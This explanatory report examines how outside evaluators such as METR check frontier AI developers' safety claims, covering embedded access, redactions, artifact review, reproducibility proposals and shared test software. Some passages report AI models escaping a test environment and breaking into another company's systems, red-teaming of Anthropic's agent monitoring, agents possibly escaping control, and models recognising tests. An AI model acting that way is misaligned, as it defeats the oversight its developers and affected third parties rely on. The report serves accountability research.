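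A review that covers promised changes is accurate only if the developer makes them. METR recommends that readers use its original review, and said it would publish a further one if the revised report contained changes that materially affected its opinions. The two published versions list the corrections METR expected from Anthropic, but they don't show whether Anthropic made them, and the arrangement did not require it to.

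Both expected changes concern how Anthropic described the survey. The seven other objections, four of them significant, concern the survey itself and the argument based on it. Rewording the report would not answer them; Anthropic would have needed to survey its staff again with better questions or present other evidence. METR suggested tracking how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power, and how much it spends on research, as earlier signs of acceleration.

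### Control over publication

METR and Anthropic had signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the reviews before publication. Its main right was to redact sensitive information, and METR could tell readers if it did. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication because the process was a pilot. It used neither right. METR could say publicly at any time that a review was under way, so outsiders might at least have noticed if Anthropic had vetoed one.

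OpenAI's contracts gave it similar control. In 2025, METR reviewed the safety tests for gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI planned to release for anyone to download and modify. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish and made one material edit at its request, removing a reference to differences between a draft paper and the published one. METR says the edit did not change its conclusions. But METR had cited those differences to show how OpenAI responded to a request for clear danger thresholds, the one urgent recommendation OpenAI had not fully met. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR warned that this work was not formal oversight.

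METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot with different terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which assessed whether AI agents used inside the companies might escape control. None had a right to approve the text, but each could withdraw without anyone announcing it. This arrangement may protect findings better than giving companies a veto, since a company that stays cannot block criticism. However, readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked what METR found. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

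Under the newest arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto its outside evaluators' conclusions but can still require redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

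METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other companies develop AI faster. METR was allowed to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

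| METR's work | Non-public material | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of gpt-oss tests, 2025 | Draft paper, description of training data, test transcripts | Approval required; one material edit |
| Review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report | Private supplement, written answers | Redaction and veto; neither used |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Information on AI agents inside four companies | No approval, but a silent exit |
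| Assessment at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data, staff interviews, private Risk Report | Redaction; most key evidence removed |

Because Anthropic gave up its veto, it can no longer suppress an unwelcome verdict. But readers who see the verdict without the evidence have to trust METR's judgment. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Another expert might have interpreted the same evidence differently, but outsiders can't check this without seeing it.

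### What closer access adds

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model and little information or time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

Evaluators have received widely varying levels of access. Many test the model through a programming interface, much as a customer would, sometimes with an unreleased checkpoint or a version that does not refuse harmful requests. This is enough to measure what the model does when prompted. Checking how the developer ran its own tests also requires drafts, transcripts and answers to questions, which METR received in the gpt-oss review. The most extensive access includes the company's live internal systems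 and the people who run them.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* uses the term "embedded assessment" for this last kind of access, which usually means working in the developer's offices. It describes the first example, from March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. The exercise revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Tests of the public model would have been very unlikely to find them because they were in the monitoring.

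But working on site doesn't guarantee good access. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had too few people to review all the records, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

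METR's longest stay so far produced the heavily redacted assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

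METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure, an index combining many test scores, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR had spent eleven weeks inside the company, but its results still depended on analytical choices, as the results of tests run from outside also do.

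The access did reveal a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall acceleration could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

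Anthropic's public sentence was compatible with its central estimate, so this dispute was more about emphasis than accuracy, but it still mattered for the safety claim. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. People who read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

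### What developers do with the findings

An invited evaluator can recommend changes, but the developer decides which to adopt. The gpt-oss review is one of the best-documented cases because both sides published a count of the recommendations.

A company cannot stop people from retraining a model it releases for download, so OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b as a malicious user might. It then measured whether the model reached "High", a threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, in biology and chemistry or in hacking. METR, an outside evaluator, read a draft paper on the method, a description of the training data and transcripts from the same procedure applied to an older model, o4-mini, but did not test gpt-oss-120b itself. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

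METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it incorporated nine of the 17. METR's table lists eight as incorporated, including five of the urgent ones, and the sixth urgent one as only partly addressed. That recommendation may account for the difference, though neither organization says so.

Some of the changes improved the numbers directly. OpenAI's o3 had beaten experts on all but one of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which is built around laboratory protocols, so a model's score on that test could matter a great deal to its classification. METR asked for more checks on it. An earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected the problems and reran all the models. It also added biology protocols with deliberate errors to the malicious training, so that the model would practise on something closer to the test.

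OpenAI only partly met one recommendation, METR's request for clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic decision based on test results, threats, safeguards and other factors. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR had helped to improve the score without learning what score would count as dangerous. An outsider who disputed OpenAI's classification would not know the thresholds either.

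Developers have also invited each other. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. A rival has expertise and computing power that many outside evaluators lack, and it doesn't depend on the other company's goodwill to stay in business, but it has a commercial interest in the result. Each company also chose tests it had built itself. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more false statements. Which behaviour is safer depends on whether a wrong answer or a missing one does more harm. The companies left readers to judge that, and neither could make the other change anything.

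*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center, provides the best evidence on how often developers respond in general. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings. They classed 211 as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

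For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers documented uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

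The 86% is therefore not the share of problems that companies ignored. A developer may fix a weakness quietly to avoid alerting attackers, or announce a fix without crediting the evaluator. It may already have found the problem itself, or it may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the evaluator made a mistake. The definition would probably also exclude some useful results of METR's reviews, since correcting a sentence about a survey changes neither the model nor its safeguards.

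These omissions could lower the figure considerably, but they would have to be very common to make it reassuring. If companies had silently dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 of the 179 significant findings (43%) would still have had no response. Undocumented fixes are also of limited use in a dispute, because outsiders can't check whether they worked.

The study does not show that inviting evaluators is ineffective, because its published totals do not separate invited evaluators from uninvited ones. Its sample includes work by academics and government institutes, some of whom presumably tested public models without an invitation. Developers may respond more often to evaluators they have chosen.

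### Dependence on the developer

The main argument for invited review is that it lets evaluators see information they otherwise couldn't. METR learned about the unanswered survey question and the private estimate of acceleration only because Anthropic chose to share them. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that inspecting sensitive systems on site can be more secure than sending the material elsewhere, and that evaluators who already know a company's systems can respond faster after an incident.

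The writer SE Gyges argues the opposite in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), saying that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company socially and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

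*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that some evaluators are funded by the developers they help to evaluate. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, so money is a smaller part of the problem here. It did receive free tokens, and it says that several AI companies have given it access and tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard for any invited evaluator to achieve, because the work requires the developer's cooperation.

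An evaluator invited by the developer might soften its criticism to be invited back. METR's record offers some evidence against this. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and three months later Anthropic gave it closer access than before. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in both that review and the next, so the record does not show how either side would behave if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

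Dishonest answers would be a more serious problem than social ties. In a 2025 pilot review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR had to assume that many of the company's answers were given in good faith, and it acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. An on-site evaluator can check some answers against the underlying data, but only where it has access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends that evaluators receive anything they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing.

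The same paper proposes ways to make findings harder to ignore. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and say whether any redactions affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and the company would publish a plan for adopting the recommendations it accepts. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and to the government if that failed. METR's October terms already let METR say whether redactions matter.

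When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September 2026, he compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. However, bank examiners have a legal right to be there, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot remove them. An AI developer can end a voluntary arrangement, although doing so might bring bad publicity. Mandatory audits would not require the developer's invitation, but they would not automatically give auditors better evidence.

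Ajeya Cotra, who led METR's Frontier Risk Report, thinks much of the discussion about auditing AI companies is premature for this reason. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies rarely make structured, standardised claims that someone could cleanly verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In the February survey, for example, Anthropic asked its staff a question whose lowest answer covered everything below 50%, then relied mainly on their answers to claim that the risk was "very low", without giving a number. If Anthropic had asked for percentages and claimed that no respondent put the chance above 1%, METR could have checked the claim by reading 16 answers.

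## Artifact review at conferences and journals

Many computing conferences have a procedure called artifact review. An artifact is the material behind a paper's results, usually code, data and instructions. The conference chooses volunteers who try to run it, and if it works, the paper gets a badge. By contrast, a developer that invites an outside evaluator chooses who checks its work.

### From submission to badge

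Artifact review usually begins after the conference has judged the paper itself. At OOPSLA, a programming conference within the 2026 SPLASH meeting, authors can submit an artifact once reviewers have accepted their paper or asked only for minor revisions. cTuning, which supports reproducible research, described what happens after submission for the MICRO 2024 conference. The chairs assign each artifact at least two reviewers, who spend about a week on a "smoke test" to see whether it runs at all and then evaluate it fully. The reviewers report problems to the authors anonymously and immediately, because the aim is to help artifacts pass. The chairs then decide which badges to award.

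Most of these conferences use the badges of the ACM, the main computing society. *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science* (2025) lists five badges.

| Badge | What it certifies |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The artifact is in a permanent public archive |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Functional | Reviewers could run the artifact, and it performs as described |
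| Artifacts Evaluated: Reusable | The artifact is also documented well enough for others to adapt |
| Results Reproduced | Another team obtained the main results with the authors' artifact |
| Results Replicated | Another team obtained the main results with materials it built itself |

The last two badges depend on who obtained the result again and with which set-up. A team repeats its own result with its own set-up. A different team reproduces the result if it uses the original set-up, and replicates it if it uses a different one. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match other sciences, so the words have the opposite meanings on badges from before mid-May 2020. Replication is closer to an independent test than reproduction is, although the second team may still copy the paper's method.

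sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, a guide for computer systems conferences, calls for results that agree with the paper's main claims within an allowed tolerance, so reviewers do not need to match every number. But according to *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026), the ACM's criteria describe what each badge means but not how to verify it, so reviewers rely on their own experience to decide whether a deviation matters. Each reviewer typically handles one to three artifacts, and the EuroSys 2025 conference needed a committee of 98.

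Under the sysartifacts rules, authors can earn the Functional badge without publishing their artifact, as long as the committee can see it. This sets a precedent for checking safety tests that are too dangerous to release.

### How often artifacts work

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, cite a study of nearly 750 machine learning papers from four leading security conferences. Only 40% had artifacts and 44% of those ran, so about 18% of the papers came with working code. They add that setting up review committees brought no statistically significant improvement. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), however, cites research on leading security conferences as showing that review improves success rates. Both findings could be true because review is optional, so artifacts that pass may work more often than the rest while the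 conference-wide average changes little.

Even the higher badges do not guarantee that others can reuse an artifact later. Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tried 97 artifacts that had earned the Results Reproduced badge and could reuse 43. Of the other 54, some had disappeared or lacked key parts, some needed resources that are hard to obtain, and others did not run within an hour. An hour is a strict limit, so these failures do not necessarily mean the results are wrong.

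Safety evaluations often involve models that only the developer hosts, and results from such models can be hard to reproduce even with usable artifacts. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 18 papers from 2024 that used OpenAI models and seemed to have complete artifacts. Only five artifacts were usable. The researchers ran each up to 30 times, or until the cost reached $500, and partly reproduced two of the five papers but none fully.

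One of those papers reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages. In 15 re-runs, the 95% interval was 45.6% to 55.3%. The paper did not specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick one. Nobody can now tell whether the original figure was wrong or came from a different model. In at least four of the 18 studies, OpenAI had withdrawn a model the researchers needed. A year after the conferences awarded their badges, half of the papers with the Reusable badge did not meet its requirements.

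Keita and Homan raise a different objection, which would apply even if every artifact ran perfectly. The Functional and Reusable badges show that code can produce results, but not that the numbers in the paper came from it. An author could submit working code but report a more favourable run. They propose that an independent program observe the experiment and sign a record of the code, settings, hardware activity and results with a key that the author does not hold. If the author later changed a number, the signature would no longer match. Their tool also counts runs, which makes it harder to report only the best one, but it cannot count runs made without it. For a safety evaluation, a signed record would rule out some kinds of fraud, but it would not reveal that the harness was too weak to show what the model could do.

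### Checklists at NeurIPS

Machine learning conferences have relied more on checklists, which authors fill in about their own papers. In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading one, introduced a checklist, a policy encouraging authors to share code, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, asked that year's reviewers whether authors had provided code. Reviewers said yes 5,298 times, but they had looked at the code in only 2,255 cases and found it useful in 1,315.

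Under the checklist instructions that *FormCoach* (2025) reprints, the conference rejects a paper before review if it has no checklist, but answering "No" is generally not grounds for rejection.

Papers have become easier to check since 2014, though checklists may deserve little of the credit. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. To estimate how many results others could reproduce, the researchers borrowed success rates from an earlier study: 86% for papers with open code and data, and 33% for papers with open data alone. In 2024, 27% of papers had open data alone, so the estimate is

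0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

The same calculation gives 28% for 2014. But the 86% comes from six successes in seven papers, which is compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 97%. The rise in sharing is therefore much better established than the rise in reproducibility.

The share of NeurIPS papers with open code grew by 5.0 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.9 points a year afterwards. The share describing their hardware grew by 0.8 points a year before it and 11.7 points a year afterwards. The checklist may have led authors to report a detail that few had included before, but it did not visibly speed up code sharing.

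### A proposal for safety claims

In May 2026, four Oxford researchers proposed stricter rules for papers that call an advanced AI model safe. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), they argue that these claims affect the most people but are often the hardest to check.

The proposed rules would cover a paper if its abstract, conclusion or policy discussion argues that a model is fit for release, is below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. A benchmark score alone would not count. The paper must also either study a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold in the EU's AI Act, or report a test of a dangerous ability such as autonomous hacking. Including such tests prevents authors from avoiding the rules by using a small but dangerous model.

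Authors would submit a *claim inventory*, which lists every safety claim, the material needed to check it and how much of that material they will disclose. It draws on STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations. Each claim also needs a *scope statement* that gives four things:

- the version of the model
- the test environment, such as offline or in live use
- the components that were running, such as monitoring or filters
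- the remaining uncertainty, including the judge model's error rate and any effect of evaluation awareness

The authors then assign each claim to one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors disclose | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would not materially raise risks | Prompts or substitutes, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions, all public | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
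| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | The material privately; a summary and the reasons for secrecy publicly | A strong conclusion with stated qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim and an explanation of why nobody can check it | Background only |

Authors have to narrow any claim that nobody is allowed to check. They can mention it as context, but cannot use it to argue that the model is below a threshold or ready for release. A paper whose main result depends on restricted evidence would not qualify as an empirical safety paper at NeurIPS. Authors therefore have a reason to accept confidential review, since they would otherwise lose their strongest conclusion.

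A panel of five to seven people would review controlled claims about weapons, hacking, deception or large-scale risk. A single expert could be enough for less dangerous material. Members would serve three-year terms and withdraw if they had co-written a paper with one of the authors in the past five years. Bodies with secure facilities, such as government AI safety institutes, would host the material, and members could not keep copies. The panel would work without the authors' names and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supports the claim.

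Few people have both the expertise and the independence to serve on the panel. The main text limits membership to academics and staff of government institutes, but an appendix also allows researchers from evaluators such as METR if no single developer supplies most of their funding. The pilot would take at most five papers per conference cycle and spend 40 to 60 hours of panel time on each. That is eight or nine hours per member, enough to read the material and check some of the scoring, but probably not to repeat a large test.

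The proposal would take three years to introduce. In the first year, NeurIPS would add five questions to its checklist, which needs no panel. The pilot would follow in the second year. In the third, accepted papers would get a label showing whether their claims are public, confidentially reviewed or restricted. If the panel found a claim in the wrong tier and the authors refused to move it, the paper would be labelled restricted. A paper that claimed the controlled tier in bad faith would be rejected.

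### A worked example

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the tiers with an invented paper about Frontier-7B, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. The paper makes three claims about chemical, biological and similar weapons.

The public claim is that the training raised the refusal rate on a published set of prompts from 71% to 94%. Anyone can repeat that test, so the authors may state the full result, including the increase's confidence interval of 19.4 to 26.7 percentage points.

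The controlled claim, based on 2,400 secret prompts, is that the model stays below a threshold for giving "medium" help to someone building a weapon. The panel receives the prompts, the judge model's instructions, the scores, the reasons for the threshold and access to the checkpoint. The panel finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope, with three caveats. The judge model's grades differed from those of most human graders on about 8% of 200 sampled answers, the tested model had no agent tools, and nobody tested whether it behaved differently because it recognised the test.

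The restricted claim is that incidents did not appear to escalate during 90 days of monitoring. The authors may mention this claim but cannot use it to help justify release.

The example also shows how much a panel could miss. If the 8% applied to all 2,400 answers, the judge would have misgraded about 190 of them. That could push the model over the threshold if its score was close enough, but the published example does not state how close it was. The invented panel also overlooks a problem with the paper's title. The title credits refusal training with keeping the model below the threshold, but according to the paper's scope statement, the tested version had its refusals relaxed and its other safeguards switched off. A low score under those conditions might show that the model lacks the ability, but not that refusal training made it safer. Readers can at least notice the mismatch from the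 scope statement.

When the panel approves a result, it certifies the evidence, as a badge does, but does not rule on safety. In the example, the panel judges whether the tests support the claim that the model is below the threshold. Someone else has to decide whether "medium" help with a weapon is an acceptable place to set that threshold.

### Corrections after publication

Reviewers will still accept some flawed papers, and machine learning conferences have few ways to correct them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, point out that journals can force a retraction or publish a correction, whereas conferences generally leave both to the authors. Their examples include a privacy paper that won an award at ICML 2022. Other researchers replied that its method was no more private than a simple baseline,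 and that its proof assumed something stronger than what it set out to prove.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences review and publish critiques in a separate track and link each one to the paper it criticises. The original authors could take part in the review. Critiques would have to concern a central claim, and reviewers would favour those that change how the field understands influential work. The track would also accept critiques of papers that draw the wrong conclusion from reproducible results. Such critiques matter for safety claims, where the reported number is often correct but its interpretation is disputed.

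A refutation can be wrong too. Schaeffer and colleagues describe one in which researchers declared a defence against attacks ineffective, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims.

According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the volunteer reproducibility challenge becomes an official track at the December 2026 conference, and failed reproductions are as welcome as successful ones. Studies must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* covers work published at top machine learning conferences and journals since 2025. A study in this track can contradict a paper, but the call gives the organisers no power to require a correction.

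AI agents are making such studies much cheaper. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from ICML 2026. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and reviewers later overturned some of the supposed refutations. As re-running studies gets cheaper, there will be more disagreements to settle.

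Retractions often do little to inform readers. Keita and Homan cite research in which 56% of computer science retractions came with little or no explanation, compared with 26% in other fields. A sample of 120 retracted papers received 672 citations after retraction.

### System cards, changing models and secret tests

A conference has power over authors only because they want to publish there. Developers do not need NeurIPS to release a model, and most of their safety numbers appear in system cards, which no conference reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies still submit their most important technical work because peer review gives it legitimacy, and that regulators give peer-reviewed findings more weight. But a company could publish a new test method at NeurIPS and use the unreviewed system card to claim that its model passed. Conference review is also slow compared with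 the pace of model releases, and new models overtook METR's nine-week review of Anthropic's February report.

Hosted models can also change or disappear before anyone checks the result. Developers could keep the tested checkpoint and give reviewers access to it, as in the Oxford proposal. Each checkpoint would come with a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files do. The hash is weak evidence unless someone outside the company can compute it. If the model is gone, reviewers can still re-score stored transcripts, but they can't re-run the evaluation.

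Secret test sets are harder to handle because both sides may have something to hide. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems*, describe this with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E what the evaluator needs to know. P_E and R_M are the same for the evaluator's secrets and the owner's needs. A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

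P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An evaluator may need the model's internal activity, which could help a thief reconstruct the model. The developer may want the test questions in order to check a bad score, but if they got into its training data, the test would be worthless for future models. Questions about weapons or hacking could also be dangerous if they leaked. Even ordinary access reveals the questions to the developer, because its servers receive them. Bucknall and colleagues say this is one reason OpenAI's o3 was not tested on the fully secret questions of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark.

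Some cryptographic methods let a developer and an evaluator compute a test result together without showing each other the model or the questions, but they are very slow for large models. A hardware method would use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should not be able to read. The developer would load the encrypted model, the evaluator would load the encrypted questions, and the enclave would run the test and release only the score. It could also sign a record of which model and test it had used, which would prevent the developer from substituting another version.

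Both sides would have to trust the hardware and agree on what leaves the enclave. If only the score came out, nobody could check the transcripts for cheating, refusals or signs that the model had recognised the test. METR could not have corrected GPT-5.4's time horizon, for example. The enclave could release a random sample of transcripts to a reviewer both sides accept, but each transcript would reveal some of the evaluator's questions and some of what the model can do.

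## Shared test software and repeat runs

Attempts to check a published result often fail because the second team cannot rebuild the first team's test, as Angermeir and colleagues found with studies of OpenAI models. Laboratories that build their tests on the same software can run each other's files directly. Repeat runs may then become easy enough to do routinely, before anyone disputes a result.

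### One test in Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs develop Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models. According to its documentation, Inspect comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations. Each test, or "task", has a dataset of questions, a solver that controls how the model works on them, and a scorer that grades the results.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often a model refuses dangerous chemistry requests. It puts 400 requests in the dataset, each with a note on what a harmful answer would contain. The solver adds standard instructions and lets the model answer once. The scorer sends each answer and its note to a judge model, which marks the answer safe or harmful. The laboratory can also use the settings in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect ai* reference to choose which requests to run, whether to shuffle them, and the format of the log.

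A second laboratory with the task file can repeat the run under the same conditions. If it also has the log, it can re-score the stored answers with a different judge. These checks remove some but not all causes of disagreement.

| Cause of disagreement | If both laboratories use the same task file |
|---|---|
| Different prompts, tools or token limits | Disappears |
| Different scoring rules | Disappears, and either laboratory can try another rule on the log |
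| Errors by the judge model | Both laboratories now make the same kinds of error |
| Chance variation between runs | Remains, but more runs reduce it |
| Changes to a hosted model | Remains unless the developer keeps the tested checkpoint |
| A model that recognises the test | Remains |
| Different views of what is harmful | Remains, but the file adopts one view |

People often disagree about what counts as harm in safety testing. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One had worked on mental health and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree. He needed group discussions and several rounds of labelling to reach acceptable agreement. Li and colleagues also cite a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, of which 94% disclosed uncertainty about their labels. Two laboratories that share a dataset will use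 the same labels, whether or not the labels are right.

### METR's change of software

METR built its own test software, Vivaria, in 2023 and later moved to Inspect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the time horizons of five models on the same tasks, measured with both Vivaria and Inspect.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
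| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The confidence intervals overlap heavily. For o3, they run from 49 to 171 minutes in Vivaria and from 39 to 150 in Inspect. These intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but METR used the same tasks both times, so it also compared the scores task by task to remove that uncertainty. In this comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR attributes the difference to these two models being somewhat sensitive to the harness, with Vivaria's drawing out slightly stronger performance.

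METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 at the same time. It also removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or scored incorrectly. On the new set, o3 scored 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect, so it no longer did worse in Inspect.

METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributes a relatively small share of the changes in its estimates to the software, and most to the new tasks and chance. Two laboratories that both use Inspect but choose their own tasks could therefore still disagree substantially.

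Even with all of its own files, METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier results. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, so METR could not retest them. Others needed significant changes to the harness or were too weak to affect the trend.

### Developers' scores and independent runs

Epoch AI, a research group, compared published scores for eight developers' models with its own runs of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. The gaps ranged from 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points, and none was statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

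The comparison could have caught only fairly large exaggerations. Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a developer's score had to differ from Epoch AI's by roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Standard errors usually include variation from the choice of test questions. If Epoch AI's do, they are too large for this comparison, because both sides used the same questions.

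Seven of the eight scores came from the developers, and six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's. If each score had been equally likely to fall above or below Epoch AI's, six or more of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time. The average difference for the seven was 1.1 points, so any bias was probably small.

A much larger gap appeared on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had scored over 25%, but Epoch AI measured about 10% when it tested the released model in 2025. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. The released model was also a different version from the one announced. Both scores could therefore be correct, but the announced score was a poor guide to how well the model customers received would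 perform.

These comparisons are dated, and they measured capability rather than safety. Multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems with definite answers are easier to score than most safety tests, so developers and outside testers may well agree less about safety results.

### Cheating rates

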